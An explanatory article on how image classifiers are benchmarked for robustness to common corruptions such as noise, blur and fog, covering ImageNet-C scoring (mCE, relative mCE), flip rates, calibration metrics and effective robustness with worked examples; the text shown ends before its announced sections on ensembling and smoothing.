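# Robustness of image classifiers to common corruptions, and the effect of ensembling and smoothing

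## What are common corruptions, and how do they differ from other tests of a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "fire truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, and researchers usually train and test them on sharp, well-lit pictures from the web. Pictures from a moving car or a cheap security camera are often noisy, out of focus, foggy or heavily compressed, and accuracy falls on them, sometimes steeply. Researchers call these everyday degradations *common corruptions*, where "common" distinguishes them from distortions that an attacker designs to fool a particular network. Ordinary tests miss the problem. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) explained that people upload the best of several shots,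 so a test set from the same collection as the training pictures only measures how well a network does on other good shots.

For each picture, the network computes one raw score per category. A final step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. The network predicts the most probable category, and that category's probability is the network's confidence. *Top-1 error* is the share of test pictures for which the prediction is wrong. *Top-5 error* is the share for which the true category is not among the five most probable. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives top-5 error as the main criterion of the ImageNet competition.

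ImageNet is the large collection of labelled photographs used in that competition, which ran every year from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition's history. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, and most published accuracies refer to the validation set. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much smaller collections of 32 by 32 pixel pictures, with 10 and 100 categories. Training a network on them takes little computation, so researchers try many more ideas there than on ImageNet.

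### Average case, worst case and new photographs

The standard definition of robustness to corruptions comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For a classifier *f*, a set of corruptions *C* and labelled pictures (*x*, *y*) from a distribution *D*, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

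The probability *P* is the share of pictures *x* for which the classifier returns the true label *y* after the corruption *c* is applied. The expectation averages that share over the corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. A classifier that gets 70% of foggy pictures and 40% of noisy ones right scores 55% if fog and noise are equally frequent, and 62.5% if fog is three times as frequent as noise.

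Hendrycks and Dietterich want the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) note in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that those frequencies are uncertain. The straightforward practice is to average accuracy over whatever corruptions the test set contains. Siedel and colleagues' best results, 93.54% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100, are averages of this kind. They measure performance on a particular list of corruptions and do not predict accuracy for any particular camera.

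Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where *δ* is a change to the pixels and *b* a small limit on its size. In practice the attacker tailors *δ* to the network and usually to the single picture as well. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error, and then shifts all pixels by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Fog does not depend on the network in this way. It can also change the picture far more than an attacker's budget would allow.

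Training can make a classifier more robust to common perturbations without making it more robust to adversarial attacks. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained 18-layer networks to sort ImageNet pictures into five animal groups. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. An ordinary network scored 0.81 under Gaussian noise (random values added to every pixel) and 0.02 under the fast gradient attack when the attacker knew its weights. Training on ten kinds of common perturbation raised the average score on those ten from 0.85 to 0.97, but the score under attack stayed at 0.02.

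The results of the reverse experiment are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that the two are independent. Networks trained on adversarial pictures had the same average score on common perturbations as the ordinary network, to within 0.01. But they scored higher under noise (0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network) and blur (at least 0.91, compared with 0.78), and lower under loss of contrast (0.78 or less, compared with 0.87) and colour changes. These gains and losses cancelled out in the average, so a list with more kinds of noise and blur would probably have shown a benefit.

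A classifier can also be tested on new pictures that nobody has altered. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid crowd workers to check the labels. For CIFAR-10, they drew new pictures from the larger collection that its makers had used. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet pictures and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures. The most accurate ImageNet model in their comparison fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

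The cause of the drop was hard to identify. Recht and colleagues attributed it to slightly harder pictures. The new pictures had been matched to the old ones by selection frequency, the rate at which human annotators accept a picture as an example of its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that errors in measuring this rate had skewed the match. After correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

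Corrupted copies avoid this difficulty. The foggy picture is the same picture with the same label, so any loss of accuracy is due to the fog. However, the fog is simulated. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call such changes synthetic shifts, and reserve "natural" for test sets of unmodified pictures. Across 204 ImageNet models, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. A good score on corrupted copies is therefore evidence that a model can handle noise, blur and similar corruptions, but only weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar photographs.

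### Inside the network

One can average the predictions of several networks without knowing their internal structure, but describing blurring within a network requires a few terms. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain most of them in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

A *convolutional layer* slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, the *feature map*, with large values wherever the input resembles the pattern in the weights. A layer has many of these weight grids, so it produces many feature maps, which are the input to the next layer.

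*Downsampling* makes the feature maps smaller. The weights may move two steps at a time instead of one, which is equivalent to computing every position and then keeping every second one in each direction, so three quarters of the points are dropped. In the networks from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a picture 224 pixels wide shrinks in steps to feature maps 7 points wide.

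The same work introduced the *residual connection*, also called a skip connection. It adds the input *x* of a few layers to their output *F*(*x*), giving *y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*, so the layers only have to learn a correction to their input. A 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.03% on ImageNet with these connections and 28.54% without them. These networks are called ResNets, and the 50 in ResNet-50, for example, is the number of layers.

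Here, *smoothing* means averaging neighbouring points of a feature map inside the network. If four adjacent points hold 1, 3, 5 and 7, a filter that weights them equally returns 4. Two other techniques are also called smoothing. Label smoothing changes the training targets, so that the target for the true category is, say, 90% instead of 100%, with the rest spread over the other categories. It is a routine training setting that Siedel and colleagues use in all their experiments. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of one picture and takes a vote, to prove that no adversarial change below a certain size can alter the result.

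### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy does not take into account the network's confidence in its predictions. Confidence matters on degraded pictures because a system that could detect unreliable predictions might request a second photograph or refer the case to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives standard definitions of two further scores that evaluate the predicted probabilities.

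The *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true category. The formula adds this up over the test pictures, but published figures are usually the average per picture. Suppose a network gives the true category a probability of 0.8 on one picture and 0.1 on another. The penalties are 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.26. NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the second probability had been 0.01, its penalty would have been 4.61.

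The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To compute the ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

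A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If ten categories are equally frequent, a program that gives each one a probability of 0.1 for every picture is right a tenth of the time and has an ECE of zero. Its NLL is high, at 2.30 on every picture. NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period in which its NLL on the same test pictures got worse. A method that improves one of the three scores therefore may not improve the others.

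### The studies that led to a benchmark

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on blur, noise, altered contrast and two kinds of compression, and found that blur and noise did the most damage. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested whether degraded pictures still contain enough information to be classified. They asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart and compared them with networks. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, but people did far better on noisy and blurred ones, even after the networks were fine-tuned (trained a little further) on the same kind of degradation. The degraded pictures therefore still contained at least a good part of the information needed to classify them.

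That experiment had only 250 training pictures, which probably limited how well the fine-tuned networks did. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures, grouped into 16 categories. These networks beat people by a wide margin on the exact distortion they had trained on. So a network can learn to cope with a given corruption, but early results on whether that skill carries over to other corruptions were mostly discouraging.

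Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned one copy of a network on noise and another on blur, and summarised accuracy over all strengths of each distortion in a score between 0 and 1. On a collection of everyday objects, the original network scored 0.58 on noise and 0.35 on blur. The copy trained on noise reached 0.79 on noise but only 0.40 on blur. The copy trained on blur reached 0.71 on blur and stayed at 0.58 on noise. To handle both distortions, they combined specialist networks, using a small extra network to weight them, but this helps only with corruptions the designer anticipated.

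Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so a lack of transfer between them is perhaps unsurprising. Geirhos and colleagues found a more striking failure between two types of noise that look much alike to people. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. Training on many distortions at once did not solve the problem. When one of the two noises was left out of training, accuracy on it was 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

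Vasiljevic and colleagues, however, found partial transfer between kinds of blur. Their network's top-5 accuracy was 90.9% on sharp pictures and 61.0% under heavy defocus. Fine-tuning on simulated camera shake raised the defocus figure to 82.4% and also helped with sideways motion blur, but fine-tuning on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on motion blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite this work as showing that training on one blur is not enough for others, which is fair for defocus but understates the transfer from camera shake. Laugros and colleagues found near-complete transfer between salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise, but their noise was mild enough that a network with no special training kept about four fifths of its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues saw transfer fail at strengths where such a network is almost at chance, and this difference in strength may well explain the disagreement.

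Training and testing a classifier on the same corruption shows little about how it handles others, and studies that each choose their own distortions and strengths are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore published a fixed test of 15 corruption types and asked researchers not to train on them.

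## How is the corruption benchmark built and scored?

ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of 15 corruption types and ran it at five strengths, which they call severities. This gives 75 corrupted copies of every picture, or 3.75 million in all. Each copy has only one type of corruption, such as fog or noise.

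### The corruption types

Three of the types are noise. Gaussian noise imitates the noise in a photograph taken in poor light. Shot noise imitates the random variation caused by light reaching a sensor in discrete particles. Impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, imitates the effect of bit errors.

Four of the corruptions are blurs. Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object. Frosted glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window. It differs from the other three because it moves pixels at random within small neighbourhoods. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compared networks trained on many kinds of altered images and found that glass blur behaved more like noise than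 like a blur.

The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness. Frost simulates ice crystals on a lens or window, and brightness simulates changes in daylight. The digital group contains contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation (the blocky look of an enlarged low-resolution image) and JPEG compression. The group names are loose, since contrast depends on lighting as much as brightness does.

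Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range of severities as "from negligible to pulverizing". They also added random variation within a severity where they could, such as by giving each picture its own fog pattern. The severities do not make all corruption types equally hard. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, misclassifies 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise and 56.5% of pictures with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities.

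Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight, unintended compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the released files are significantly harder to classify than pictures given the same corruptions in memory, just before classification. The difference is hard to see, but it lowered accuracy on several corruption types.

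Networks that take small images need their own versions of the benchmark. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruption types and severities to the 10,000 test images of each CIFAR dataset, and are stored as uncompressed arrays, which avoids the JPEG problem. Tiny-ImageNet-C applies them to images 64 pixels wide. Shrinking ImageNet-C images instead would remove some of the noise, because it averages neighbouring pixels. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) gives this kind of distortion as the reason for using Tiny-ImageNet-C.

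It is unclear how far results on the small versions apply to larger pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, reported that scores on corrupted 32 by 32 pictures did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 paper includes CIFAR-10-C but does not repeat this warning. A gain on CIFAR-10-C alone is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness on photographs of ordinary size.

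### The rule against training on the test corruptions

The 2018 version of the paper ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions, while the 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may also train on other images, and may use routine alterations such as cropping and mirroring or other distortions such as uniform noise.

Anyone who designs a method also has to choose settings, such as the strength of a blur filter, and choosing them by their ImageNet-C score would be a mild form of training on the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply four extra corruption types for this purpose, one per group:

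- speckle noise, which tends to be stronger where the picture is brighter;
- Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more;
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens;
- saturate, which makes colours stronger or weaker, as photo editing often does.

Mintun and colleagues object that the four extra corruption types are too similar to the test types to be very useful for validation. Speckle noise closely resembles shot noise, and Gaussian blur closely resembles defocus blur. Settings that work well on the extra types will probably work well on the 15 test types too, but that is little evidence that they will work on a corruption that resembles neither set. The objection seems right insofar as the aim is robustness to unknown corruptions.

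The training rule has the same problem, because a network can train on something that resembles a test corruption but is not identical to it. Mintun and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic alteration, and overlaid randomly altered copies of each training picture. None of the alterations was motion blur, but the networks trained with geometric alterations, such as shifts and rotations, did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean pictures, while those trained with colour alterations did not. Overlaid copies of a shifted picture look much like motion blur. Following the rule exactly therefore does not guarantee that the test corruptions are new to the network. It is even harder to know what models trained on huge collections of web pictures have encountered, which is one motive for a later benchmark, LAION-C.

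### Corruption error and relative corruption error

An error rate of 60% would be good on impulse noise and poor on altered brightness. To put the types on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each type by AlexNet's error on the same type. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of network *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are

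$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

Papers usually give both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can achieve a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all pictures, clean ones included. The relative corruption error takes this into account by comparing only the *rise* in error above the clean error:

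$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)} .$$

The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. The clean error is subtracted at each of the five severities before summing, although the formula in the paper lacks the inner brackets that would make this clear. The published results for Gaussian noise confirm it. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and ResNet-50's corruption error is 80%, which implies an average error of about 71% for ResNet-50. The clean errors are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. Subtracting them at every severity gives (71 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or about 104%, which is the figure in the paper. Subtracting them only once, after adding up the five severities, would give about 83%.

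One of the two scores can improve while the other gets worse. In an invented example, AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5% and an average error of 80% on some corruption, while a newer network has 23.9% and 62%.

- The corruption error is 62 / 80, or 77.5.
- The newer network's error rises by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so the relative corruption error is 38.1 / 36.5, or about 104.

The newer network makes 18 fewer mistakes than AlexNet per hundred corrupted pictures, but it loses slightly more accuracy when the corruption is added. The corrupted error rates in this example are made up, while the clean ones are the real figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50. ResNet-50's actual benchmark scores show the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0.

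Someone choosing a classifier for a camera in a foggy place should look at the error on foggy pictures and can ignore how that compares with the clean error. But testing whether a change to a network helps more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones requires something like the relative score.

The relative score can also mislead, because a poor classifier has little accuracy to lose. If a third network in the example had a clean error of 60% and a corrupted error of 80%, its relative corruption error would be 20 / 36.5, or about 55. That is far lower than the newer network's 104, even though the third network is no better than AlexNet on corrupted pictures and much worse on clean ones. A low relative mCE is a good result only if the clean error is also low.

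### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a companion test, ImageNet-P, for small changes that should not affect the prediction. It turns each validation image into ten short sequences, one for each perturbation, with more than 30 frames in each. The perturbations are two kinds of noise, two blurs, snow, brightness, and small shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of scale. In a shift sequence, the image slides sideways by one pixel per frame.

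The *flip probability* is the share of neighbouring frames between which the network's top prediction changes. With *m* sequences of *n* frames each, there are *m*(*n* − 1) pairs of neighbouring frames, so

$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{\text{number of neighbouring pairs with different predictions}}{m(n-1)}.$$

Noise has no natural order in time, so for noise sequences the benchmark compares each frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its *flip rate*, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. On the scale sequences, ResNet-18 changes its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time and AlexNet 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%.

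A result on ImageNet-P can't substitute for one on ImageNet-C, because the flip rate formula does not include the true label. A program that answered "toucan" for every picture would have a perfect flip rate of zero. A real network can also be more accurate than another but less stable. ResNet-18 has a lower mCE (84.7) than VGG-19 (88.9), an older network without residual connections, but a higher mean flip rate (72.8% compared with 66.9%).

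### Why published scores are often not comparable

Many papers use these test sets without following the original scoring, and the differences can be larger than the gains that the papers report.

The most common variation leaves out AlexNet and reports plain average error or accuracy. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption error on each corruption type by AlexNet's error on that type gives ResNet-50's actual error rates, which average about 61%. The same test results can therefore appear as an mCE of 76.7, a mean error of 61% or a corrupted accuracy of 39%. A reader who mistook the mCE for an error rate would think the network much worse than it is.

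The choice can also change which of two networks ranks higher, because dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to the corruption types on which AlexNet has lower error. In another invented example with only two types, AlexNet's errors are 90% and 60%, network A's are 60% and 40%, and network B's are 70% and 31%. A has the lower mean error (50% compared with 50.5%), but B has the lower mCE (64.7 compared with 66.7).

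Some papers keep the division but change the reference network. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, trained a program to predict a classifier's robustness from its weights, which required robustness scores for thousands of classifiers. They called the score mCE, but divided by the errors of a ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR. This is reasonable for their purpose, and Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do. But a score of 90 then means "somewhat better than that ResNet-18", so it cannot be compared with a score of 90 relative to AlexNet.

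Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also averaged over 19 types, adding the four validation types to the 15 test types. The two sets are easy to combine because software does not always separate them. For example, PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a Python package that applies the corruptions to any picture of the right size, lists all 19 together. Adding the validation types lowers AlexNet's mean error only slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%. The more serious concern is that a method tuned on the validation types would then be partly scored on them.

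The choice of severities probably matters more. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested networks that keep adjusting themselves to the pictures they receive, using severity 5 only. With a single corruption type at a time, their adapted ResNet-50s classified 75 to 78% of CIFAR-10-C pictures correctly. Mintun and colleagues report a mean error of 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C (73.0% accuracy) for a different network with ordinary training and no such adjustment, but they averaged over all five severities, including the mild ones. The difference of a few points between the two results therefore doesn't measure the benefit of adaptation.

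*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to remove the trace of a corruption from a network's internal representation of a picture. It also reduces the test to save computation, by using pictures from only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Telling 10 categories apart is much easier than telling 1,000 apart, so its accuracies can't be compared with ordinary ImageNet-C scores.

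Compression of the released image files may also affect scores. Taori and colleagues kept corruptions applied in memory separate from those in the released files, and so counted 38 corruption types where others count 15 or 19. Mintun and colleagues applied all corruptions in memory and report a mean error of 58.1% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, about three points below the 61% implied by Hendrycks and Dietterich's results on the released files. The two networks were trained with different settings, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to compression. But the gap is as large as many of the improvements in this field, even though neither network had special training for robustness.

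A few authors replace the error rate in the formula with another quantity, such as NLL. Comparing two networks is generally safe only if both were tested on the same files, corruption types and severities, which usually means comparing results within one paper. Papers that report the error for each type and severity are much more useful than those that report only an average, since readers can calculate whichever score they need.

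### What the average hides

The table shows ResNet-50's results on five of the 15 corruption types, using figures from Hendrycks and Dietterich. ResNet-50's error rates are calculated from its corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates, and are rounded.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 77 | 83 | 107 |
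| Glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 89 | 126 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |

An mCE of 76.7 describes only the last of these rows well. The network classifies about two thirds of the images correctly when the brightness changes, but fewer than a quarter under impulse noise.

ResNet-50 loses only about 23 points of accuracy to JPEG compression, compared with 53 to impulse noise, yet JPEG compression has the highest relative corruption error of the five types, at 132 (last column). The ratio is high because it is divided by AlexNet's loss, which is even smaller for JPEG compression, about 17 points. One extra percentage point of error therefore adds about 6 points to the relative corruption error for JPEG compression but only about 2 for impulse noise. As a result, a few types on which AlexNet lost little accuracy have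 a large influence on the relative mCE.

The average also gives extra weight to groups of similar corruptions. Three of the 15 types are noise, and if glass blur behaves like noise too, more than a quarter of the mCE depends on how well a network handles random changes to individual pixels. A method that lowered the corruption error by 15 points on those four types but did nothing for the other eleven, such as fog, would still lower the mCE by 4 points and could be described as improving "corruption robustness".

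The average can also hide gains. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran each picture through a standard noise-removal program before passing it to a ResNet-50, and the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. Their explanation is that the program helped with noisy pictures but slightly blurred the others, and that this harm outweighed the gain. The method might still have been worthwhile for a camera whose only problem is noise.

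Averaging over severities also hides differences between networks. A network with errors of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities gets the same score as one with errors of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%. The first would be the better choice where degradation is usually mild, and the second where it is usually severe.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on which corruption types the benchmark includes. Mintun and colleagues built a new set of ten corruptions, chosen to be as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error on the new set (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). They then tested two other training methods on both sets. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training picture, had an error of 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches,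 had 49.3% on ImageNet-C but 56.6% on the new set, so it lost most of its advantage over ordinary training. The remaining advantage came mostly from two of the ten new types. Without them, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

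## Do classifiers that are more accurate on clean images hold up better on corrupted ones?

Classifiers that are more accurate on clean images are usually more accurate on corrupted ones too. Whether their accuracy also drops less under corruption depends on the architecture, the type of corruption and how the drop is measured.

### From AlexNet to ResNeXt

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a range of networks from the 2010s, all trained on clean ImageNet images. More accurate networks have since appeared, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they shaped the later debate.

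| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

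Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose by 19.6 points and average corrupted accuracy by about 18 points, from 21% to 39%. The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images therefore grew slightly, from about 35 to 37 points, which raised the relative mCE from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

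DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block, does not fit this account. It makes 1.7 more errors than ResNet-50 per hundred clean images, yet its mCE is 3.3 points lower. Something other than clean accuracy, either in the network or in its training, must explain this advantage.

ResNeXt-50, which splits the work of each block among parallel branches, is more accurate than ResNet-50 on both clean and corrupted images, and its gain on corrupted images is larger than its clean gain would predict. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mean corruption error (mCE) fell by about 1.2 points for each point drop in clean error. ResNeXt-50 has 1.0 point less clean error than ResNet-50, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower.

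ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101 are the same type of network in different sizes. The larger one has a clean error 1.9 points lower and an mCE 6.0 points lower, which is again a bigger drop in mCE per point of clean error than the earlier rate. The larger DenseNet has a similar advantage over the smaller one. Hendrycks and Dietterich took this to suggest that extra capacity and redundancy help on corrupted images in particular. Their tests of networks slimmed down to save computation are consistent with this. For example, a CondenseNet had a clean error of 26.3%, close to DenseNet-121's, but a higher mCE, 80.8.

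Some networks are exceptions because they are more accurate on clean images but do worse on corrupted ones. SqueezeNet, a very small network, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images and slightly less accurate on corrupted ones. VGG-19 is 2.6 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images but has a higher mean corruption error (mCE).

These comparisons all use a single trained copy of each network, and the copies often come from different sources, so the effect of the architecture can't be separated from that of the training settings. A larger collection of models is needed to tell how unusual a result like DenseNet-121's is.

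### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed measuring *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on a changed test set minus the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take many ordinary models and measure each one's accuracy on the clean and on the changed test set. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no special aim of robustness.
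2. Convert each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues found that it gave the best straight-line fits.
3. Fit a straight line to the converted accuracies. Converted back to percentages, the line gives a baseline *β*(*x*), the expected accuracy on the changed set for a model with clean accuracy *x*.
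4. Subtract the baseline from the accuracy that the model actually achieves.

With acc₁ for clean accuracy and acc₂ for accuracy on the changed set, the effective robustness of a model *f* is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Taori and colleagues published the clean accuracy and average corrupted accuracy of most of their models, which is enough for a small worked example. Take five ResNets as the ordinary models. Their clean and corrupted accuracies are 69.8% and 35.0% (18 layers), 73.3% and 40.5% (34 layers), 76.1% and 41.6% (50 layers), 77.4% and 46.1% (101 layers), and 78.3% and 47.8% (152 layers). A least-squares fit gives

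$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{corrupted})=1.117\times\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean})-1.551.$$

A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each training image, has a clean accuracy of 77.5% (logit 1.239). For that clean accuracy, the line predicts a corrupted logit of −0.167, or 45.8% accuracy. The model's actual accuracy on corrupted images is 50.8%, so its effective robustness is about +5 points.

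The ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 41.6% accuracy on corrupted images, about 2 points below the 43.7% that the line predicts. AugMix raised corrupted accuracy by 9.2 points. The improvement in clean accuracy would predict about 2 of those points, and the other 7 are an additional gain in robustness. The exact split depends on which models are used to fit the line, and fitting it to all 78 of Taori and colleagues' ordinary models would give somewhat different figures.

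High effective robustness does not make a model good. One ResNet-50 in the collection, trained to resist adversarial attacks, classifies 57.9% of clean pictures and 31.8% of corrupted ones correctly. AlexNet is about as accurate on clean pictures (56.5%) but reaches only 21.6% on corrupted ones, so the adversarially trained network is far above the trend. It is also about 10 points worse on corrupted pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with a plain comparison that they call *relative robustness*, the accuracy on the changed set with the special training minus the accuracy without it. They regard a method as useful only if both numbers are positive. (Relative robustness is unrelated to relative mCE, despite the name.)

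### How closely do networks follow the trend?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected, the ordinary models lay almost exactly on the line. The *r*² of the fit, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, rounded to 1.00. Changing the architecture or training on a half, a quarter or as little as a thirty-second of the ImageNet pictures moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it.

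Corrupted accuracy follows clean accuracy less closely. Nine of the ordinary models have a clean accuracy between 78.8% and 79.3%, but their average corrupted accuracies range from 43.3% to 52.1%. The two models with the lowest corrupted accuracy are ResNet-50s adjusted for larger images, which may put them at a disadvantage. Without them, the range is still about 4 percentage points.

DenseNet-121, one of the exceptions from 2019, is still an exception by these accuracies. It is 1.7 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but 2.0 points more accurate on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-50, also an exception in 2019, is not one here, because Taori and colleagues' copy has 77.6% clean and 45.6% corrupted accuracy, which is within half a point of the line through the five ResNets.

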